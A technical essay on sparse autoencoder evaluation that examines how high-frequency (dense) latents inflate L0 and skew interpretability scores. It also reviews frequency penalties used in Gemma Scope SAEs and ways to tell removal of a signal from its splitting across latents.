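*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measured the share of latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens in several families of SAEs. The median share was typically 0.02% to 0.04%. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that would be three to seven latents, which together add about 3 to 6 to L0. The highest share was 10.18%, in a JumpReLU SAE on a Pythia model. Even if this SAE had only 4,096 latents, about 417 of them would fire that often, adding at least 375 to L0.

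*Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, set a target of keeping latents above 10% frequency to less than 2% of the dictionary. With $K$ fixed at 50, however, an SAE can't have more than 500 of these latents, because each accounts for at least 0.1 of the 50 active latents on average. That is 1.5% of the 32,768 latents in the collection's smaller SAEs, so every finished SAE would meet the target, even if all 50 active latents were dense.

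The frequency threshold for counting a latent as dense matters too. In histograms for SAEs with an L0 of about 70, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a small separate peak of high-frequency latents in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Gated SAEs lacked the peak but had a "shoulder" of latents that fire between 1% and 10% of the time. A shoulder like this can add as much to L0 as a separate peak, since 260 latents at 3% contribute the same as 26 at 30%.

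Researchers could avoid this guesswork by reporting how much of L0 comes from latents that fire on more than 1%, 10% and 50% of tokens. The entry for the first SAE in the table would then read "an L0 of 64, including 12 from 40 latents above 10%". Anyone who has drawn a frequency histogram already has these numbers. Researchers should also say whether they counted special tokens.

L0 also gives every firing the same weight, whether or not it affects the model's prediction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a complementary measure. They multiplied each active latent's activation by an estimate of how much its decoder direction changes the score of the correct next token, ignored the signs, and converted the results into shares $q_i$ that add up to 1. The effective number of active latents is then

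$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big).$$

If four active latents account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the effect, the effective number of latents is about 2.6. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a higher L0 spread the effect more evenly over the active latents, particularly in TopK SAEs, though they warn against drawing conclusions about quality from this. The effective number could help separate dense latents that influence many predictions from those that fire often but change little.

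### An early deletion experiment

Samuel Marks directly tested what an SAE loses without its most frequent latents. In late 2023, he and Aaron Mueller released two sets of SAEs in a forum post, *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*. They trained the SAEs on the outputs of the feed-forward layers in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, using about 800 million tokens and an L1 penalty. One set had 8,192 latents per SAE, and the other had 32,768 and a penalty three times as strong.

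The smaller SAE at layer 3 had an L0 of 175.3, which is very high for activations with only 512 dimensions, and its histogram had a spike of high-frequency latents. Marks and Mueller suspected that these latents were uninterpretable but helped a lot with reconstruction, which made the SAE's statistics look deceptively good.

In a comment on the post, Marks described deleting the most frequent latents until L0 matched that of the larger SAE at the same layer. He had to delete all 2,041 latents that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens to bring L0 just below 40. He predicted that "loss recovered" would be about 72%. This metric is usually the share of the damage from removing a layer's output that the SAE's reconstruction repairs, so a perfect reconstruction would score 100%.

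| Layer 3 SAE | L0 | Live latents | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 latents, before deletion | 175.3 | about 4,800 | 90.2% |
| The same SAE after deletion | just under 40 | about 2,800 | 77.9% |
| 32,768 latents, stronger penalty | 39.9 | about 7,400 | 76.5% |

The deleted latents were a quarter of the dictionary but had accounted for 77% of L0. Not all of them were dense by the 10% standard. Their mean frequency was about 6.6%, so at most about 930 could have fired on more than 10% of tokens.

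After the deletion, the smaller SAE's loss recovered was nearly six points above Marks's prediction and slightly above the larger SAE's. Its reconstruction error was worse than the larger SAE's. Marks gave that error as 0.27, but the post's original error figures were wrong, and 0.27 isn't comparable with the corrected ones, which are 0.018 for the smaller SAE before deletion and 0.044 for the larger one.

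Marks took the result as evidence that high-frequency latents are disproportionately useful for reconstructing parts of the activations that don't matter to the model's computation. He also suggested that it might be better to train an SAE with too weak a penalty and then prune its frequent latents.

However, the pruned SAE might have matched the larger SAE mainly because the larger one was poor. Its stronger L1 penalty shrinks activations more, and only 23% of its latents were alive. Compared with the original SAE, the deletion more than doubled the unrecovered loss, from 9.8% to 22.1%. The remaining latents were not retrained, and retraining might have repaired some of this damage.

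Marks and Mueller speculated, with "very low confidence", that the spike came from their method of reviving dead latents, which they last applied 10,000 steps before training ended. Revived latents tend to fire very often at first. The method may have enlarged the spike in their SAEs, but it can't explain dense latents in general, because the JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues had them without it.

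### Why average scores miss dense latents

An automated interpretability (auto-interp) score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a written explanation of the latent. Researchers usually report the average score of a uniform random sample of latents, which includes almost no dense latents because they are a small fraction of the total.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for example, had five people rate whether 405 latents from 81 SAEs each responded mostly to one thing (yes, no or maybe). If fewer than 0.06% of the latents in each SAE were dense, the study had at most about a one-in-five chance of including a dense latent. (That percentage comes from SAEs with an L0 below 100, and some of the rated SAEs had an L0 of about 150, so the chance may have been a little higher.) They also computed automated scores for 1,000 latents from each SAE, which would include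 fewer than one dense latent on average. *Gemma Scope* (2024) repeats these results and concludes that there is little discernible difference between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. That may be true of typical latents, but the studies could hardly have detected a difference in the dense ones.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately pathological SAE. Most of its latents each fire on one specific bigram (a pair of consecutive tokens), and the few others reconstruct everything else. Suppose the activations have 2,304 dimensions. Two latents pointing in opposite directions for each dimension, or 4,608 in total, can copy any vector exactly. In a dictionary of 131,072, that leaves 126,464 latents for bigrams. If the bigram latents score 1 and the copying latents score 0, the average score is 0.96, even though the SAE explains almost nothing about the model.

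Smith and colleagues therefore also weight each latent's score $a_i$ by its firing frequency:

$$\bar a_{\text{freq}}=\frac{\sum_i p_i a_i}{\sum_i p_i}=\frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i p_i a_i .$$

The weighted score is the expected score of a randomly chosen firing, rather than of a randomly chosen latent. In the bigram SAE, about 2,304 copying latents and at most one bigram latent fire on each token, so the weighted score is about 0.0004.

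Nobody would be fooled by the bigram SAE, because its L0 is above 2,300. But the gap between the two averages persists at ordinary values of L0. In the earlier example with 40 dense latents, suppose that dense latents score 0.1 and the others score 0.7. The uniform average is 0.699, almost the same as if the dense latents didn't exist. The weighted average is

$$\frac{12\times0.1+52\times0.7}{64}=0.59 .$$

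A uniform sample gives an unreliable estimate of the weighted average. Of 1,000 latents sampled from this SAE, only two or three would be dense, but they would have about a fifth of the total weight, so the estimate would depend heavily on which ones were drawn. It's better to sample latents with probability $p_i/L_0$ and take a plain average of their scores.

Frequency weighting has its own drawbacks. It treats weak firings, which are often the hardest to explain, the same as strong ones. The score also depends on the text, as firing frequencies do. A high score doesn't mean a latent is informative. Olmo and colleagues point out that a large enough SAE could learn one latent for every activation in its training data. Its reconstruction error would be very low, but we would learn nothing from it.

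### Interpretability and frequency

Marks inspected four randomly chosen latents from layer 3 of his smaller SAE, all from outside the spike, and even these become harder to explain as they fire more often:

| Firing frequency | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | The line break after the "field of the invention" section in patents |
| 0.9% | "is" in the phrase "this is" |
| 2.6% | The last token of file or variable names made up of several tokens |
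| 3.5% | Certain LaTeX terms, words between full stops in web addresses and code, and other unrelated text |

Four latents are weak evidence, but larger studies found the same tendency. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that high-frequency latents in JumpReLU SAEs tend to be less interpretable than others, and that they become more interpretable as the SAE gets sparser. Smith and colleagues grouped latents by frequency and found that auto-interp scores fell as frequency rose in SAEs at every level of sparsity. When they weighted the scores by frequency, nearly all of their SAEs also scored lower at a higher L0. The exceptions were JumpReLU SAEs at high L0, including those trained to avoid high-frequency latents, which the next section covers.

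Cunningham and Conerly had found earlier that the problem depends on L0. They rated 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from "no discernible pattern" to "clear pattern with no deviating examples". They saw no clear difference between standard, Gated and TopK SAEs. To keep the test blind, they hid each latent's weakest activations, which look noticeably different in Gated and TopK SAEs. The ratings therefore don't cover the range where a frequent latent is most likely to look like noise.

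They then examined the densest latents separately, and those in a TopK SAE with 256,000 latents and $K=20$ didn't seem pathological. At higher values of $K$, some SAEs had several latents with frequencies of 20–50% and no clear explanation. An SAE with $K=100$ had dozens of dense latents that they called "largely uninterpretable". They concluded that researchers should aim for greater sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work complicates that advice, since an SAE with too low an L0 can lose its dense latents by mixing frequent features into rarer ones.

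A similar pattern exists outside language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structure. An early version of the study compared the most and least stable latents (those that do and don't recur across training runs) and found no difference in interpretability. It had matched the two groups on frequency, which put both in a high-frequency band where almost no latent had a clear explanation. The study then restricted its sample to latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. This was sensible for studying stability, but the resulting scores don't describe the most frequent 40% of latents.

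### Dense features with an explanation

These results show that dense latents are harder to explain, but some do have explanations. In their April 2025 update, Chen and Batson at Anthropic looked at the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

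Chen and Batson had plausible explanations for six of the ten. Many were basic features of tokenization or grammar, such as:

- words that carry content (the densest feature of all)
- places where the sentence is unlikely to end
- line breaks
- commas
- possible ends of sentences or clauses

Chen and Batson were surprised that interpretable dense features existed at all, since with 30 million features available, one might expect training to split each of them into many narrower ones. Because it didn't, they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. They also suggest that the four unexplained features might each cover part of a subspace that would be easier to interpret as a whole.

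The evidence is limited because Chen and Batson covered only ten features in one transcoder and judged the explanations by inspection, without scoring them. The geometry also differs from that of SAEs. One feature marks places where a sentence can end and another marks places where it probably can't, yet the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors was only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect opposite pairs in a transcoder, because its features represent transformations and not just directions in the activations. But the densest of the ten features resembles some of the dense SAE latents that Sun and colleagues found, which respond to meaningful words.

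Six out of ten is still much better than "largely uninterpretable". Part of the difference may come from what the inspectors were looking for, since a latent for content words has no topic, and someone expecting one could easily dismiss it as noise.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers usually start interpreting a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. For a rare latent, these may be fairly typical of its firings. But if a latent fires on half of 100 million tokens, the top 20 examples are only the most extreme of 50 million firings. For example, the strongest activations of the "repetition" latent in GPT-2 small look nothing like a random sample of its activations.

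The strongest examples also don't show where the latent is inactive. For a latent that fires on 50% of tokens, not firing is exactly as informative as firing, and explaining the latent may require comparing the two cases. Someone who sees 20 verbs and nouns can't tell whether the latent responds only to verbs and nouns, to all content words or to every token, unless they also see tokens where it doesn't fire.

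Auto-interp methods include examples where the latent doesn't fire, but these are hard to find for a dense latent. If a latent fired independently on 30% of tokens, only about one 30-token passage in 44,000 would contain no firing at all, compared with 88% of passages for a latent that fires on 0.43% of tokens. Real dense latents often fire in long runs, so passages with no firing are more common than this, but they are probably unusual text, such as a table or a long stretch of code.

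Firing often can lower a latent's score even when the explanation is good. Smith and colleagues have a language model estimate how strongly a latent fires at its peak in each passage, and the score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. Suppose a test has 20 passages, and the latent fires on ten of them, each with a different strength. An explanation that only identifies which ten passages activate the latent achieves a correlation of about 0.93. If the latent fires somewhere in all 20 passages, an explanation can score above zero only by predicting the strength. The test may therefore be harder for dense latents than for rare ones, which could account for some of the decline in scores with frequency.

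The choice of text can also mislead. In the same April 2025 update, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a feature that looked specific to bomb-making in its published examples. When they wrote more varied prompts, it also responded to usernames and code containing "bomb". One username activated it at 115% of the highest value in the published examples, compared with 89% for a question about making a bomb. They recommend experimenting with new prompts. This would be even more useful for a latent that fires on half of all tokens.

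Some dense latents probably can't be interpreted from any selection of passages. Latent 14325, for example, tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, which isn't visible in the text.

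## What happens when training suppresses dense latents?

Since dense latents are hard to explain, some researchers have tried to train SAEs that don't learn them. Google DeepMind did this twice in 2025, first in a small experiment and then in a large public collection of SAEs. The dense latents largely disappeared both times. The activations still contained the signals those latents had represented, but it is much less clear how the SAEs handled them.

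### The quadratic-frequency penalty

An L0 penalty depends only on the mean firing frequency, so Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. With $\hat p_i$ again standing for latent $i$'s firing frequency in a batch, the penalty they describe has the form

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\hat p_i+\frac{\hat p_i^{\,2}}{f_0}\Big)=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat p_i\Big(1+\frac{\hat p_i}{f_0}\Big).$$

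The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The researcher chooses $f_0$, the frequency at which the two terms are equal. Well below $f_0$ the penalty is roughly linear in the frequency, and well above it the squared term dominates. Smith and colleagues tried two values of $f_0$, with the aim of suppressing latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. Here are the costs for $f_0=0.1$, in units of $\lambda$:

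| Firing frequency | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty | Cost per firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | 0.0043 | 0.0045 | 1.04 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.039 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 1.20 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 3.00 | 6 |

With the standard L0 penalty, a latent's threshold settles where its borderline firings reduce the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average, however often the latent fires. The extra term raises this required reduction to $\lambda(1+2p_i/f_0)$. If a latent fires on 30% of tokens, its borderline firings must reduce the error by seven times as much as those of a very rare latent. As in ordinary JumpReLU training, the penalty's gradient reaches only the thresholds, so its direct effect on a dense latent is to cut off the weakest firings.

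Penalizing only the square of the frequency would be simpler and wouldn't need $f_0$, but Smith and colleagues point out that it would also remove rare latents. The sum of the squares is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat p_i^{\,2}=M\big(\bar p^{\,2}+\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\big),$$

so for a given mean frequency, training would minimize the variance and push every latent towards the mean. The cost of one more firing would be proportional to the latent's current frequency. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would pay a thousandth of what a latent at 1% pays. Training would lower its threshold until it fired much more often, including on tokens that have little to do with its feature. Rare latents would disappear by becoming common. The linear term prevents this because every firing then costs at least $\lambda$.

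### The incentive to split

The penalty also rewards an SAE for replacing one dense latent with several rarer ones. Suppose a latent fires on 30% of tokens, and the SAE could divide those tokens evenly among several latents that never fire together. With $f_0=0.1$, the costs in units of $\lambda$ would be:

| Replacement | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent at 30% | 0.30 | 1.20 |
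| 2 latents at 15% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 latents at 10% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 latents at 3% | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The L0 penalty is the same in every row because the SAE has the same number of active latents on every token, but the quadratic-frequency penalty falls by two-thirds when ten latents replace one. Neither penalty increases just because more latents are used. Replacing each of 50 dense latents with ten would take 500 latents, or 0.4% of a dictionary of 131,072.

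Dividing the tokens among several latents isn't always easy, however. A latent fires wherever the activation's component along its encoder vector is large enough. If two latents have the same encoder vector but different thresholds, the one with the lower threshold fires wherever the other does, so they don't split the tokens. Two latents with opposite encoder vectors can each cover one side of a line, but any further division has to use other information. A latent for "late in the sentence" might become one latent for late positions in legal text and another for late positions in code. Each of these could look like an ordinary topic latent, so someone inspecting them one at a time could miss the position signal.

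A signal with two or more dimensions is easier to divide among latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies features whose values lie on a curve or surface. It trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points on a circle and found that the SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" the circle with more latents that each fire less often. The paper warns that SAEs may do this instead of representing rarer features.

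A frequency penalty would strongly favor tiling. Suppose a circular signal is present on every token. Four latents at right angles can reconstruct it, each firing on half of the tokens. Forty latents spaced around the circle, each firing on 5%, can do it almost as well. Both arrangements have two active latents per token, so an L0 penalty is $2\lambda$ for each. Adding the quadratic term with $f_0=0.1$ raises the penalty to $12\lambda$ for the four latents but only $3\lambda$ for the forty. The dense subspace in Gemma 2 2B has many dimensions, so an SAE trained with such a penalty could tile parts of it in the same way.

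### The test on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data. They compared SAEs trained with the new penalty to standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency histogram much the same, particularly for one of the two values of $f_0$. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, but still compared favorably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

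The small loss in reconstruction suggests that other latents represent much of what the dense latents would have represented. An SAE trained with the penalty from the start can learn to do this, unlike the finished SAE that Marks pruned. But the penalized SAE could also have left that signal out and used the freed firings to reconstruct something else, and we can't tell which happened from the total error.

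The interpretability results depend on how the scores are averaged. A uniform average showed no clear pattern, with Gated and TopK SAEs scoring slightly higher than the JumpReLU variants. When Smith and colleagues weighted the scores by firing frequency, the new SAEs tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. At high L0, the new SAEs' scores rose with L0, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. The new SAEs still had some interpretable latents at the upper end of their frequency range.

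Splitting a latent into rarer ones that are just as hard to explain wouldn't improve the weighted score. In the earlier example with a weighted average of 0.59, if each dense latent became ten rarer ones with the same low score, there would still be 12 low-scoring firings per token and the average wouldn't change. So the higher scores mean the firings became easier to explain, on average.

That could still be partly an effect of the test, which may be harder for latents that fire in every passage. Splitting a dense latent could then raise its score even if the new latents reflected the model no better than the original did. Researchers could check this by scoring the old and new latents on passages where both fire, using only the strength of the activations.

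### The dispute over the penalty

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether their penalty was an improvement. They hadn't tested the SAEs on downstream tasks such as steering or probing. They also thought that dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody had interpreted, or that some might be legitimate and others not, in which case a penalty on frequency alone would be too crude. They themselves raised the possibility of splitting, writing that the penalty might be "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". They added that this could also be happening in Gated SAEs, which have few dense latents even without a frequency penalty.

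The reader who called the penalty ad hoc had also worried that it would split real dense directions. The penalty per firing is several times larger for a dense latent than for a rare one, although a dense latent's firings each take fewer bits to describe. The reader had given description length as an example of a less ad hoc measure.

The researchers replied that the penalty was a proof of concept that others might build on, and that they would probably have checked it further if they had been continuing their SAE work. Their team was deprioritizing fundamental SAE research at the time, partly because simple linear classifiers had detected harmful requests better than SAE latents did.

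The reply also defended ad hoc training methods, arguing that machine learning has often progressed without principled justification and that this is fine as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader agreed but doubted that auto-interp scores measure this. This is the weak point in the case for the penalty, because the supporting evidence is mainly auto-interp scores and total reconstruction error, and a split latent could do well on both.

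Sun and colleagues later wrote that their findings challenge efforts to remove dense latents with "ad-hoc" penalties, citing the DeepMind note. Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both. Their strongest evidence is the retraining experiment, which removed the dense subspace from the training data. A frequency penalty leaves that subspace in the data, so the SAE must either represent it with rarer latents or fail to reconstruct it. Neither would make the SAE more faithful to a model that uses dense signals.

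The argument is weaker for any unexplained dense latents that are noisy mixtures of sparse features, because a penalty that split them into those features would improve the SAE. But the penalty applies in the same way to a latent that combines unrelated topics and to one that tracks position, where splitting is harmful.

### How to tell removal from splitting

The most direct test is to measure the reconstruction error inside the dense subspace. Train a standard SAE and a penalized one on the same activations, and let $\mathbf{P}$ project onto the subspace spanned by the standard SAE's dense latents. For each SAE, calculate

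$$U_{\mathbf{P}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\|^2},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation. If $U_{\mathbf{P}}$ is much higher for the penalized SAE, the penalty removed the signal from the dictionary. If it is about the same, rarer latents now reconstruct it. Measuring the whole subspace also avoids a problem with comparing latents one by one, since *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that individual dense latents change with the random seed anyway.

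A second measurement can show how rarer latents divide the signal. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains SAEs with a penalty meant to make their latents harder to decompose, and has to rule out similar side effects. It notes that if splitting is genuine, a latent in the ordinary SAE should fire together with several different latents in the penalized one.

The choice of co-occurrence measure matters when the frequencies are so different. Suppose a dense latent fires on 30% of tokens and one of its pieces fires on 3%, always where the dense latent fires. Their phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is only

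$$\frac{0.03-0.3\times0.03}{\sqrt{0.3\times0.7\times0.03\times0.97}}\approx0.27,$$

even though the split is perfect. The share of the piece's firings that fall on the dense latent's tokens is more informative. It would be 100% here, compared with 30% if the two were unrelated. Researchers would also need to check that the pieces add something along the dense latent's decoder vector, because a latent for an unrelated topic could happen to fire on the same tokens.

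Together, the two measurements would distinguish three outcomes:

| Outcome | Error inside the dense subspace | Latents that fire on the dense latent's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Signal removed | Much higher | Contribute little along its decoder vector |
| Latent split | About the same | Several, with decoder vectors close to the original |
| Signal absorbed by other features | About the same | Many, each combining its own direction with part of the original |

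The third outcome would resemble Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that when L0 was too low, latents for other features absorbed part of a frequent feature. It would probably mislead SAE users the most, because latents that seemed to represent one sparse feature would also carry a dense signal.

### Later SAEs that limit frequency

Google DeepMind kept penalizing high-frequency latents in its next public collection, but through a secondary penalty. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The main sparsity penalty is also quadratic, but it depends on the gap between L0 and a chosen target, not on the frequencies of individual latents.

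An aggressive version of this secondary penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues measured the frequencies on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens. Because the main penalty keeps L0 close to its target, other latents fire more when dense latents are removed. If dense latents would have supplied 12 of a target of 64 active latents per token, the other latents must supply those 12 instead.

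The SAEs for Gemma 3 1B had no latents with frequencies above 10%, but interpretability still fell slightly as frequency rose, so the decline is not limited to dense latents. Higher L0 didn't significantly affect interpretability, whereas in the earlier experiment nearly all SAEs had lower frequency-weighted scores at higher L0. The penalty might explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and scoring methods.

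The evaluation of these SAEs doesn't include versions trained without the frequency penalty or test for splitting. The penalty's effect would be hard to isolate anyway, because McDougall and colleagues also used Matryoshka training, which requires several nested parts of the dictionary, from small to large, to each reconstruct the activations without the rest. A small part has too few latents to use ten on one signal, so Matryoshka training may discourage splitting while the frequency penalty encourages it.

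A different approach assigns frequencies to latents in advance. Papernotes' *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, a summary of a paper on recovering features with SAEs, describes a method that divides the latents into groups with target frequencies from 10% to 0.01%. Training alternates between updating the weights by gradient descent, with the biases fixed, and adjusting the biases. The method lowers the bias of any latent that fires more often than its group's target and raises the bias of latents that hardly fire. The idea is that features will migrate to latents with matching frequencies.

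This limits how often a latent can fire, whereas the DeepMind penalty only adds to the loss when it does. In the earlier example, a dense latent reduced error by 400 units per firing with $\lambda=10$. At 50% frequency and $f_0=0.1$, the quadratic-frequency penalty would be 60 per firing, so the latent would still be worth keeping if the SAE had no lower-loss way to represent the signal. With a 10% ceiling, it couldn't keep firing at that rate, however useful it was. A signal present on every token would have no group with a matching frequency, so it would have to be spread over several latents or left out.

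### A separate component for dense signals

Sun and colleagues recommend the opposite approach, which is to design SAEs with capacity set aside for dense subspaces. The transcoders in the Gemma Scope 2 collection already have something similar. Their output is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input to a feed-forward layer and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the prediction of its output. The last term, called a skip connection, is a linear map that operates on every token and isn't subject to the sparsity penalty. It can model the linear part of the layer's computation without using any latents. McDougall and colleagues found that it lowered the reconstruction error at a given L0. In the attribution graph they examined, which traces how latents contribute to a prediction, fewer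 latents were needed to account for a given share of the influence. They didn't measure how many dense latents the skip connection replaced.

An SAE can't use an unrestricted skip connection because setting $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}$ to the identity matrix would reconstruct the input perfectly without using the latents. The connection has to be limited to a few dimensions. The PC1 bypass in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* is the one-dimensional case. A version for dense latents would need more dimensions and a different way of choosing them, because most dense latents in Gemma 2 2B lie largely outside the top five principal components. One option is to train a standard SAE, find its dense subspace, and pass that subspace around a second SAE.

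The sparsity measure for an SAE with a dense bypass should include the bypass dimensions. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the roughly 105 dense latents might span about 50 directions if most were in opposite pairs. A 50-dimensional bypass would add 50 numbers to the description of every token, whereas 105 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens add only 21 to L0 on average. Comparing the two SAEs only by the L0 of their other latents would make the bypass look much better than it is.

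Another option is to make a subspace the basic unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups the latents into blocks of $r$ and, on each token, keeps the $s$ blocks whose pre-activation vectors have the largest norms. A block counts as one active unit however many dimensions it uses. A penalty on the singular values of the product of each block's encoder and decoder matrices shrinks the dimensions that the block doesn't need. The paper shows that a single block can represent a multi-dimensional feature and that, under its assumptions, the best solution recovers the feature's subspace.

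One two-dimensional block could represent both position signals in the earlier example, for which an ordinary SAE needs two pairs of opposite latents. The block would give the same reconstruction whichever axes it used within the plane, which would remove the ambiguity that makes dense latents change with the random seed. It would still be active on nearly every token and take up one of the $s$ places. Researchers would have to interpret a plane instead of four separate latents, and find out which directions in it the model uses.
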